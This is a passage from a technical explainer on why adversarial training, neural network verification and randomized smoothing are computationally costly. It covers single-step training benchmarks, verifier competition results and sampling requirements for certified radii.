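Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the loss is close to linear early in training, so a careful multi-step attack gains little at that stage. Gupta and colleagues took a similar view because early adversarial examples become outdated. They proposed delayed adversarial training, which begins with ordinary training and switches to PGD later.

If a share p of the epochs has no attacks, the average step costs

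3p + (1 − p)(2K + 3)

units. With ten rounds and attacks in only the second half of training, this comes to 13 units instead of 23. Gupta and colleagues reported cutting training time by a factor of up to 2.5 with comparable robustness. By this count, that would mean leaving out the attacks for about 70% of the epochs.

Another option is to begin with FGSM and switch to PGD. If the switch comes halfway, the average computation is 14 units, barely more than with an ordinary start, and the network trains on adversarial examples throughout. With either start, the saving depends on how late the switch can come. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that, in the worst case, the FGSM version takes as much computation as PGD. Pan and Yao did not include delayed training in their benchmark, so the benchmark offers no direct comparison with N-FGSM.

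### Using idle GPU capacity

Zhan and colleagues found that a small network leaves spare capacity on powerful GPUs, and they designed AttackRider to use it. On their four-GPU server, the program reads six batches, runs one ten-round attack on all of them, shuffles the adversarial examples and splits them back into six batches. It then updates the weights once per batch.

AttackRider saves time by running ten rounds in sequence instead of sixty, with the same number of units per image. If one attack takes ten times as long as an update, six batches normally take as long as 66 updates. AttackRider would reduce this to 16, a speedup of 4.1. In practice, it cut PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 162 minutes to 47. This speedup of about 3.4 is smaller because updates have overheads too.

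The drawback is that the examples go slightly out of date, because by the sixth update the weights have changed five times since the attack. This did little harm, as accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.77% with AttackRider and 46.72% without it. But when the team made one large update on all six batches instead of six separate ones, training took only 32 minutes and accuracy fell to 42.58%.

AttackRider narrows the gap in training time between PGD and single-step methods. N-FGSM took 36 minutes on the same hardware and reached 43.60% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD with AttackRider took 11 minutes longer and was about three percentage points more robust. Applying AttackRider to N-FGSM reduced its time to 24 minutes, a smaller saving than with PGD because a single-step attack has less work to share.

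The method needs a small network and a powerful GPU. A single RTX 4090 could fit only one batch with ResNet-18 and an eighth of a batch with a WideResNet. With 64-by-64-pixel images, even the four-GPU server could fit only two batches, and PGD training time fell from 340 minutes to 228. The method looks well suited to small control policies trained on large GPUs, but Zhan and colleagues tested it only on images and tabular data.

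Other methods of reducing computation can also fail to save time when a server has spare capacity. BulletTrain attacks only the images that are close to being misclassified. On this server it took 173 minutes, longer than ordinary PGD training, because attacking fewer images saves no time when overheads take up most of the running time.

### The April 2026 benchmark

The papers above use different networks, schedules and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 methods, including PGD baselines, in one codebase. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. Every method ran for 100 epochs with the same optimiser and no extra data, and they repeated each run three times. They measured accuracy under PGD attacks of 10, 20 and 50 steps, under AutoAttack, and under CR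 Attack, which comes from their own research group.

The table gives training time and accuracy under AutoAttack for a selection of the methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 time | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet time | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 117 min | 50.5% | 117 min | 26.9% | 476 min | 19.8% |
| GradAlign | 94 min | 48.0% | 94 min | 25.4% | 599 min | 17.9% |
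| NuAT | 49 min | 50.1% | 52 min | 14.4% | 255 min | 10.2% |
| FGSM-PGI | 44 min | 49.9% | 44 min | 26.3% | 187 min | 19.6% |
| LIET | 43 min | 50.0% | 39 min | 26.6% | 191 min | 19.9% |
| Free | 33 min | 44.3% | 33 min | 21.8% | 138 min | 13.5% |
| N-FGSM | 32 min | 47.8% | 34 min | 24.9% | 136 min | 18.8% |
| FGSM, random start | 32 min | 43.1% | 34 min | 21.4% | 135 min | 16.3% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 30 min | 48.6% | 31 min | 26.2% | 167 min | 18.7% |

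LIET, which removes label information during training to prevent collapse, comes closest to matching PGD on all three datasets and takes between a third and two fifths of PGD's time. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from gradients saved earlier in training, is nearly as robust. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or even surpass PGD. It is fair to say they match it, but LIET's lead over PGD on Tiny-ImageNet is only 0.11 percentage points, less than the variation between runs.

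No method in the study is best on every measure. LIET's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images is 50.5%, seven points below PGD's. FGSM-PGI needs 18.6 GB of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, four times as much as PGD, probably because it stores information for every training image. NuAT has the best AutoAttack result of any single-step method on CIFAR-10 but does badly on the two harder datasets. GradAlign takes longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet and is less robust.

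Some methods are also unreliable from run to run. ELLE, another method that encourages linearity, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.3, about what you would expect if one run in three collapsed. A developer who trains only once could therefore end up with a network that has almost no robustness.

As with SSAT, the ranking depends on the attack. Under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, LIET is more accurate than PGD training (56.0% versus 54.2%), but under AutoAttack it is half a percentage point less accurate.

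The choice of baseline matters even more. Weight averaging uses a running average of the weights from throughout training as the finished network. Pan and Yao write that they applied it to every method, but they list PGD both with and without it. Plain PGD reaches only 44.3% on CIFAR-10, and N-FGSM would appear to beat it by more than three points. Averaging puts PGD almost three points ahead and adds only 1% to its training time.

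The results also warrant some caution because Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, one of the strongest entries, and do not state ε or the number of PGD rounds. The accuracies resemble those of other studies at ε = 8/255, and the training times suggest seven to ten rounds.

### Is robustness now free?

A single-step method needs at least 1.67 times as much computation as ordinary training for the same number of epochs, according to the count of passes in *Fast is better than free*. The paper's description of its method as "no more costly than standard training in practice" therefore isn't quite true, and the most robust single-step methods need even more computation. The benchmark has no ordinary training run, but by this ratio one would take roughly 19 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 32 for N-FGSM and 43 for LIET.

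A step of free training takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training, but free training needs more steps. De Jorge and colleagues ran it for 96 epochs to get results comparable with 30 epochs of the other methods, so it took 3.2 times as much compute as 30 epochs of ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues compared free training with a 13-hour ordinary run in 2019, but faster learning-rate schedules have since shortened ordinary training by more than they have shortened free training.

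The weaker claim that robustness need not take several times as much computation is fairly well supported for small images and small perturbation bounds. On CIFAR-10, at bounds up to about 4/255, N-FGSM is within 1.2 points of ten-round PGD while using less than a quarter of the computation. At 8/255, newer methods such as LIET close most of the gap that N-FGSM leaves. At 16/255, or on SVHN at 8/255, N-FGSM loses four to nine points. For full-size ImageNet photographs, *Fast is better than free* covers only 2/255 and 4/255, and compares its method with free training instead of PGD.

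These single-step results are all for the ℓ∞ norm. Zhan and colleagues used the ℓ2 norm in their tests on tabular data and left out N-FGSM because robustness to ℓ∞ attacks does not carry over well to ℓ2 attacks. The results also come from fairly small training runs. Pan and Yao's rules exclude extra data and larger networks, while the record CIFAR-10 network described earlier used ten attack rounds and 500 million samples. It is still an open question whether a single-step method could reach the same accuracy at that scale.

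None of these experiments trained a policy. If simulation takes 80% of ordinary training time, then by the formula in the previous section, a single-step attack would add only 13% to the total, compared with about 130% for a ten-step attack. However, a policy's training data change as it learns, which may make a collapse in robustness harder to predict. Developers would need to test the policy regularly during training with a multi-step attack, since the single-step attack would not reveal a collapse.

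## Why can it take minutes or hours to prove that a network is robust at one input?

A proof that a network is robust at an input has to cover every permitted alteration, so a failed attack is not enough. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 1/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same. That gives 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. These are too many to test one at a time, so a verifier has to analyze the whole set at once.

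Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, state the problem in terms of the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust at an input x₀ if

min over x in B of μ(x) > 0

where μ is the margin and B is the set of inputs within ε of x₀. One input in B with a negative margin is a counterexample and settles the question. So does a proof that the margin stays above some positive number throughout B. For a policy, the scores belong to actions instead of classes.

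*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) divides verifiers into two kinds. Complete verifiers compute the exact answer but can take exponential time. Incomplete verifiers compute an approximate bound, which may be too loose to determine whether the network is robust.

### Why each undecided neuron can double the work

Most networks that people verify use ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the neuron is on) or zero otherwise (it is off). If every neuron stayed either on or off throughout the region, the network would reduce to one linear formula there, which is easy to minimise. But undecided neurons are on for some inputs in the region and off for others, and each one doubles the number of on-off patterns that the verifier may have to check.

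If checking a pattern took only 0.05 ms, the time for one forward pass in the illustrative 50 ms controller, ten undecided neurons would take up to 51 ms to resolve, slightly more than the control period. Twenty would take up to 52 seconds, thirty up to 15 hours, and forty could take more than a year and a half.

No known method avoids this growth on every network, because the problem is NP-hard. Marzari and colleagues credit this result to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. One way to show it is to turn 3-SAT, a famous hard puzzle, into a network. The goal of the puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every condition in a list, where a condition might be "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test networks built this way in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each input stands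 for one variable and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Half of the network checks the conditions, and the other half rejects any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample is then a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

NP-hardness only concerns the worst case. The competition included 100 of these puzzle networks, each with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all within the time limit of about 100 seconds per network.

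### A proof by hand

A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how verifiers work. The unaltered input is 0 and ε is 1, so x can be anything from −1 to 1. The neurons and the margin are

a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x + 0.5)

μ = b − a + 0.2

At x = 0, the margin is 0.7. The task is to prove that it stays above zero for every x from −1 to 1.

The quickest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. Here a lies between 0 and 1, and b lies between 0 and 1.5. The margin is smallest when b is smallest and a is largest, so it is at least 0 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.8. Because this lower bound is negative, we still can't tell whether the margin ever falls below zero. The bound is loose because it combines b = 0, which needs x to be −0.5 or less, with a = 1, which needs x to be 1, and no single input meets both conditions.

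A linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. It encloses an undecided neuron between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph over the region, so a is at most (x + 1)/2. For the lower line, any slope s from 0 to 1 is valid, so b is at least s(x + 0.5). Putting these into the margin gives

μ ≥ s(x + 0.5) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.2

With s = 1, the right-hand side is x/2 + 0.2, which has a minimum of −0.3 at x = −1. With s = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.05 everywhere. This is much better than −0.8, but it is still negative, and no other slope improves on it.

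The last step is to split neuron a into its two cases:

- If a is off, x is at most 0 and a = 0. Since b is never negative, the margin is at least 0.2.
- If a is on, x is at least 0, so b must be on too. The margin is then (x + 0.5) − x + 0.2 = 0.7.

The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is robust. Two undecided neurons could have required four cases, but splitting on a was enough, because b didn't matter in one case and a decided it in the other. Branch and bound repeats this procedure on a large scale. It computes a bound, splits the problem if the bound is too loose, and discards each part once a bound proves the network robust there. Its running time depends mostly on the number of splits, which is hard to predict.

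### What each kind of verifier costs

Computing interval bounds takes about as long as two forward passes, or 0.1 ms in the illustrative controller, because the program can carry the midpoint and half-width of each interval through the network separately. The bounds can prove robustness but cannot find a counterexample, and in ordinary networks they get looser with each layer.

Linear bounds such as CROWN take far more computation than the example suggests. To bound the margin, the program works back from the output to the input, replacing each neuron with one of its lines. This takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. But drawing a neuron's lines requires limits on its input, and getting tight limits means repeating the calculation for every neuron in the earlier layers. Each of the small ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, has 300 neurons in six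 layers. Finding an upper and a lower limit for each neuron takes 600 calculations. Each calculation goes back through half the network on average, so the total is roughly 300 forward passes, or 15 ms at the controller's speed. By the same count, an image network with 100,000 neurons would need about 100,000 passes. Using interval bounds for the earlier layers avoids most of this computation but makes the lines less accurate.

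α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. The α refers to adjusting the slopes of the lower lines by gradient steps, as in the change from s = 1 to s = 0.5 above. The β refers to a way of including the splits in the bound calculation. The computation for one bound is multiplied by the number of parts. With 1,000 parts, an ACAS Xu network would need 300,000 forward passes if the program recalculated every limit, or 15 seconds at 0.05 ms each. Reusing the limits from before the split would reduce this to a few thousand passes, with looser bounds.

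A verifier can split the range of an input instead of a neuron. Halving the range of each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network gives 32 parts, whereas halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would give 2³⁰⁷². A control policy that takes input from a few sensors is therefore much easier to verify this way than one that takes input from a camera.

Solver-based tools such as Marabou assign on-off states to some neurons, check whether any input could produce them, and record the combinations that are impossible. In the example, "a on, b off" is impossible, and a solver that has recorded this can skip every larger pattern that contains it. The number of forward passes is not a very useful measure of the work here, because the solver spends most of its time on systems of equations and inequalities. In the tests by Troxell and colleagues, Marabou's average time ranged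 from 5.6 seconds on the easiest group of networks to 508 seconds on the hardest, with a limit of 600 seconds.

| Method | Bound in the example | Approximate cost | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.8 | 2 forward passes | Proof or undecided |
| Linear bounds, fixed slopes | −0.3 | 1 forward pass per neuron | Proof or undecided |
| Linear bounds, adjusted slopes | −0.05 | Several times the cost with fixed slopes | Proof or undecided |
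| Branch and bound | 0.2 | One linear bound for each part | Proof or counterexample, given enough time |
| Solver-based search | 0.2 | Seconds to over ten minutes | Proof or counterexample, given enough time |

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition whose organisers run every verifier on the same problems, using rented machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. Because the benchmarks change, the scores do not show how much faster verifiers became in a year.

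Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The regular track had 3,373 instances, with an average limit of 141 seconds. Most teams, including the α,β-CROWN team, chose a machine with 32 virtual CPUs and an A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory. Marabou did not enter.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, by finding 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

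Ladner and colleagues also include a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs a PGD attack and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, so attacks find most of the counterexamples, but most of the proofs need something stronger than a single linear bound. These counts slightly understate what linear bounds can prove, because SuperSimple has results for only 17 of the 24 benchmarks.

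| Benchmark | Weights in the network | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 20 s | 100% | 76.2% |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 116 s | 100% | 49.5% |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 61.5% | no result |
| Malbeware (malware detection) | 102,000–1.5 million | 100 s | 100% | 99.3% |
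| CORA (image classification) | 575,000–1.1 million | 30 s | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 80.0% | 16.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 88.5% | 17.5% |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 1,200 s | 100% | no result |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16 but decided only 61.5% of the properties of vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGGNet16 properties let the attacker change only one pixel, which leaves far fewer neurons undecided than a change to the whole image.

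The shares also depend on how the instances were chosen. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that basic linear bounds could already verify, so the 80% and 88.5% apply to the harder images that remained. SuperSimple could have proved almost none of them.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. That could be an advance, but the benchmark contains almost no instances with known counterexamples, so wrongly reported proofs would go undetected. Errors in a verifier can make its certificates wrong. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, while NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one.

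Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu benchmark. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit. A single proof for a harder network can still take days, according to the CORA benchmark proposal.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, supplied its most difficult image networks, six of which he had trained specifically to be verifiable. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, making the network wider raised the share of tasks that timed out from 6.6% to 14.3%.

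With so many time-outs, it is hard to tell which of those two networks is more robust. α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of images for the narrower network and 60.3% for the wider one, but if all the undecided images were robust, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%. Settling this would take more computation.

### Verifiers tested on networks known to be robust

When every verifier times out on an instance, nobody knows whether a proof exists. In work published in May 2026, Troxell and colleagues avoided this problem by building networks that are robust by construction, so a correct verifier with enough time should prove every instance.

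One of their designs uses pairs of neurons that receive the same total but have different biases, like a and b in the hand-worked example. Since x + 0.5 is always greater than x, b can never be smaller than a, and the margin can never fall below 0.2. A person who notices this can prove robustness in one line, but a verifier that bounds the two neurons separately loses the connection and has to recover it by splitting. The real instances repeat the pair at many positions in an image.

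In another design, the team calculated the exact distance to the nearest counterexample and set ε to between 50% and 99.99% of that distance. Other designs use pairs of neurons that can never both be off, networks in which each layer shrinks any change, and small attention modules, the main component of transformers.

The team ran five verifiers on 225 instances, most with a limit of 600 seconds. The table gives the number of proofs from each of four verifiers.

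| Design | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different biases | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 |
| ε set relative to the exact distance | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 |
| Pairs never both off | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| Smallest margin at a corner of the region | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 |
| Output constant over the region | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Alterations shrink at each layer | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
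| Attention modules | 35 | 35 | 35 | 17 | 0 |
| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 225 | 193 | 188 | 160 | 122 |

α,β-CROWN left 32 instances undecided, or 14%. NeuralSAT failed to prove 16%, PyRAT 29% and Marabou 46%. The fifth tool, nnenum, proved just over 100 instances.

Much of the difference between the tools comes from which networks each can read. Marabou returned errors on all 57 attention and polynomial instances. On the other 168, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each proved 142, PyRAT proved 143 and Marabou proved 122. The tools also fail on different instances. NeuralSAT does best when ε is close to the exact distance, and PyRAT does best on pairs that are never both off, so running several verifiers would prove more instances than running any one alone.

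Network size does not fully explain the difficulty. In the exact-distance design, α,β-CROWN could not decide 12 of the 31 networks within ten minutes, although each has only two hidden layers of at most 100 neurons. It proved all five instances with constant output in an average of 3.6 seconds, although one of those networks had 50 layers. The number of undecided neurons does not fully explain the difficulty either. Troxell and colleagues found that it had little effect on time-outs when the margin depended on only a few inputs.

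Marabou reported five counterexamples that could not exist, NeuralSAT reported two and nnenum reported one. The team attributes many of these to rounding, because limited-precision arithmetic can make a margin very close to zero come out negative. Separate tests on non-robust networks exposed a more dangerous bug that could let a popular verifier report a proof when a counterexample existed. The verifier's developers have since fixed it.

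The study ran all the tools on a server with 32 CPU cores, but α,β-CROWN is designed to use a GPU, so it would probably be faster on the competition hardware. The team also confirmed the 22 polynomial instances by a numerical search for counterexamples instead of a proof, so one or two of them might not be robust. People do not normally design networks to be hard to verify, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often a proof would fail on an ordinary network.

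### Why average times mislead

Most proofs finish quickly, but a few take much longer. The first 36 ACAS Xu instances in the competition results all use networks of the same size. ACT's median time on them was 2.0 seconds, but its mean was 7.6 seconds because one instance took 99 seconds, more than a third of the total. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on the same 36 instances, so how long the slowest proofs take depends on the verifier as well as the problem.

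Time-outs make averages even less informative. In one group of five polynomial networks, α,β-CROWN proved two in an average of 8.9 seconds and timed out on the other three at 300 seconds. Troxell and colleagues report a mean of 187.5 seconds with the time-outs included, although every run either finished much sooner or was stopped at 300 seconds. The mean mostly reflects the time limit, and would be about 1,800 seconds if the limit were 3,000 seconds and the same three instances remained undecided. Leaving out the time-outs gives a mean of 8.9 seconds, which describes only the easy instances.

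The slowest tasks can also account for most of the total computing time. The 2,994 tasks that timed out on Kaulen's networks used 832 hours without producing a result. If the other 57,006 tasks had averaged ten seconds each, they would have taken 158 hours.

When proofs have a deadline, the useful measure is the share that finish in time. A verifier that takes 10 ms on 99% of inputs and 10 seconds on the rest would meet a 50 ms control period for 99% of decisions, even though its mean time is about 110 ms. At 20 decisions a second, a hard input would still come up about once every five seconds on average, and each one would take 200 control periods to verify.

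Those misses would probably cluster in parts of a drive, because proofs tend to take longest when the margin is small. In the polynomial tests, α,β-CROWN proved all five instances when the region stopped 0.005 short of a known point on the decision boundary, but only one of five when the gap was 0.0001. For a policy, a small margin means a slight change in the observation could switch the action, for example from "forward" to "brake". The verifier is therefore most likely to run out of time in the states where a certificate would be most useful, and a robot may stay in such a state for many steps.

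## Why does randomized smoothing need thousands of model evaluations for one input?

Randomized smoothing avoids the search that makes verifiers slow, because it only runs the network on noisy copies of the input and counts how often the network predicts each class. It works with networks of any size or design and needs one model evaluation per copy. The developer chooses the number of copies in advance, but a certificate with a large radius can require 100,000.

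Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave randomized smoothing its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They trained the network on images with random noise added, so that it could recognise noisy images. Adding noise requires no extra passes through the network, so a training step takes no more computation than in ordinary training. Almost all of the extra computation comes after training, each time someone uses or certifies the classifier.

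### From votes to a radius

The noise is Gaussian, which means that the program shifts each number in the input by a random amount with standard deviation σ. To certify one input, the program takes four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note which class gets the most votes.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit p on the class's true share of the vote, so that p is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
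4. If p is above one half, report the class with a certified radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 needs new noisy copies because a small sample tends to overestimate the probability of whichever class is most common in it.

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) is 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2. Suppose σ is 0.25 and "cat" wins 99,000 of the 100,000 votes. The lower limit p is then about 0.989, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.29, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57.

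The formula comes from working out how badly the network could behave, given its votes. The noise around an input x forms a cloud, and a share p of that cloud falls in the region that the network calls "cat". If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the cloud moves too, and part of it may leave the region. Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss is greatest when the region has a flat edge at right angles to the move. The edge then lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and after the move "cat" keeps a share of

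Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

This share falls to one half when r reaches σΦ⁻¹(p), so "cat" wins the vote at any shorter distance. We cannot prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because if the network had exactly this flat edge, "cat" would lose the vote just beyond that distance.

The radius is an ℓ2 distance, so it is not comparable with the ℓ∞ bounds in most of the experiments above. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.5 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1) evenly across them can change each one by only about a third of a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Even the smallest ℓ∞ bound in the ImageNet training results, 2/255, allows a change six times as large at every pixel.

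### Why a larger radius takes so many samples

However many copies the network classifies as "cat", it might classify the next one differently, so the lower limit never reaches 1. If all n votes agree, the limit at an error rate of 0.001 is 0.001^(1/n), which approaches 1 slowly as n grows. The table shows the resulting radius and the radius for an input where 80% of the votes agree.

| Noisy copies | Radius if all votes agree | Radius if 80% of votes agree |
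|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.39σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.70σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.83σ |
| Unlimited | No limit | 0.84σ |

Each further σ of radius takes many more copies than the one before. With unanimous votes, a radius of 1σ takes 40 copies, 2σ takes about 300, 3σ about 5,100 and 4σ about 218,000. Raising the confidence by cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.0001, takes only a third more copies.

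For the input with 80% agreement, going from 1,000 noisy copies to 100,000 adds only 0.13σ to the certified radius. More samples give a more precise estimate of the network's true vote share but cannot raise it. The largest sample sizes are therefore useful mainly for inputs on which the votes are almost unanimous, and only if someone needs to know how large the radius is.

A developer could also increase σ, which lengthens every radius in the table without requiring more noisy copies. But stronger noise hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier trained with σ = 0.25 was 67% accurate on unaltered images, and they certified 49% of images as correctly classified at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.00, accuracy fell to 44%, and they certified 12% at a radius of 3.0.

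### Predicting takes fewer samples than certifying

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to evaluate 100,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet photograph on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU, or about 1.1 ms a copy. A CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds. They certified only 500 ImageNet images for each classifier, which takes about 15 hours. Park and colleagues estimate that the full set would take 1,500 hours.

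Finding the winner of the vote without certifying a radius takes far fewer copies. The program only has to show that one class is ahead, and a small sample is enough when the lead is large. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and 65% of the predictions were correct. The program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to pick a winner at an error rate of 0.001. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

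An attacker can make abstention much more common. The certificate guarantees that "cat" still has the largest share anywhere within the radius, but that share may be barely above one half. If an alteration makes the vote 51–49, an even chance of telling which class is ahead requires about 27,000 copies, compared with about 30 for an 80–20 vote. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

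Even a developer who never computes a certificate has to run the network many times per prediction, because the guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not to a single run. With 100 copies, a smoothed classifier makes 100 forward passes, while an adversarially trained network of the same size makes one. A policy that uses such a vote to choose its actions must repeat the vote at every step.

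### Stopping once there is enough evidence

Fixing the radius in advance saves the most computation. A test of whether the certified radius is at least 1σ can stop as soon as the lower confidence limit on the top class's probability passes 0.841. If the model assigns 100 noisy samples to the same class, that is more than enough evidence.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to certify an input in stages. The program starts with a small sample and takes a larger one only if the result is still unclear. Each extra test adds a chance that a lucky run of votes will produce a false certificate, so the permitted error has to cover all the stages together. Staged sampling cut the mean certification time by a factor of up to 55. The longest time, which is what matters for a deadline, hardly changes because an input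 close to the threshold still goes through every stage.

Horváth and colleagues used part of the saved computation to run several networks instead of one. Averaging the outputs of 3 to 10 networks, trained in the same way from different random starts, increased the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over the best single network. The networks' errors on a noisy copy partly cancel out, which raises the true vote share; extra copies cannot do this. To limit the added computation, the program runs a few networks first and runs the rest only if those disagree.

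If the radius is not fixed in advance, the program can choose how many noisy copies to classify for each input. Park and colleagues tested a rule for this, based on work by Seferis and colleagues. The program classifies 100 copies, estimates the vote share, and looks up how many more it needs to keep the loss of radius below a chosen percentage. With a maximum of 10,000 copies and a permitted loss of 1%, it used between 5,500 and 6,400 on average across four image datasets. Allowing a 5% loss reduced this to between 2,200 and 2,400.

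Another option is to keep sampling until more copies would hardly change the radius. This also has a statistical problem, because a program that repeatedly checks its result can stop during a lucky run. Confidence sequences solve this by using limits wide enough to hold at every sample size at once, so the program can stop at any point. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) credits Voráček with applying them to smoothing in 2024.

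Park and colleagues also tested early stopping, checking after every 1,000 copies. On average, it used 6,400 to 7,500 copies at a tolerance of 1% and 1,500 to 3,200 at 5%. But they computed the final radius with an ordinary confidence limit, which assumes a sample size fixed beforehand, so the stated confidence does not strictly hold. A true confidence sequence would probably need somewhat more copies.

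### Reusing votes from a related network

Developers often change a network slightly after certifying it, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits. They could then reuse the old results instead of certifying the new network from scratch. If the original network labels at least 95% of an image's noisy copies "cat", and the new network's label differs on at most 1% of them, then the new network must label at least 94% of them "cat".

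Showing that the two networks rarely disagree takes few samples. Agreement on all of about 690 copies is enough to show that the disagreement rate is below 1%, at an error rate of 0.001. Measuring the new network's own share precisely enough to prove that it is at least 94% would take nearly 5,000 copies. The two error rates add up, so the combined certificate is slightly less certain than the original.

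This method helps with certifying a fixed test set, where the old votes have been saved. A robot's camera keeps producing new images, for which there are no old votes to reuse.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and usually answer in text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number of noisy copies at tens or hundreds of thousands, a serious obstacle for these models because each copy must pass through a very large network. The robot model that needs 50.65 ms for one action on a Jetson would need about five seconds for a vote over 100 copies and more than eight minutes for 10,000, if it processed them one at a time.

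Text answers are also harder to count as votes, because two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. The paper describes most defences for generative models as purely empirical. The few certificates that existed covered simple cases, such as an attacker who replaces characters in a prompt.

### RRISE: predicting the vote with a second network

All the methods above still run the network on noisy copies of every new input. RRISE, which Park and colleagues published in June 2026, avoids this by using a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the vote from the original input.

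To train the surrogate, the program first runs the real vote on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and records each class's share of the votes. It then copies the original classifier and retrains the copy's final layer to predict those shares from the image without noise. An earlier surrogate by Bhardwaj and colleagues used similar training data but treated the predicted shares as correct, so one overconfident prediction could produce a false certificate.

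RRISE corrects for overconfidence with a calibration step. The program takes some images that the surrogate has not seen, runs the real vote on each, and records how far the surrogate's prediction for its chosen class exceeds the lower limit from the vote. It then picks an offset δ large enough to cover this excess on a chosen proportion of the images, such as 75% or 99%. For a new input with a predicted share of q, the certified radius is

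R = σΦ⁻¹(q − δ)

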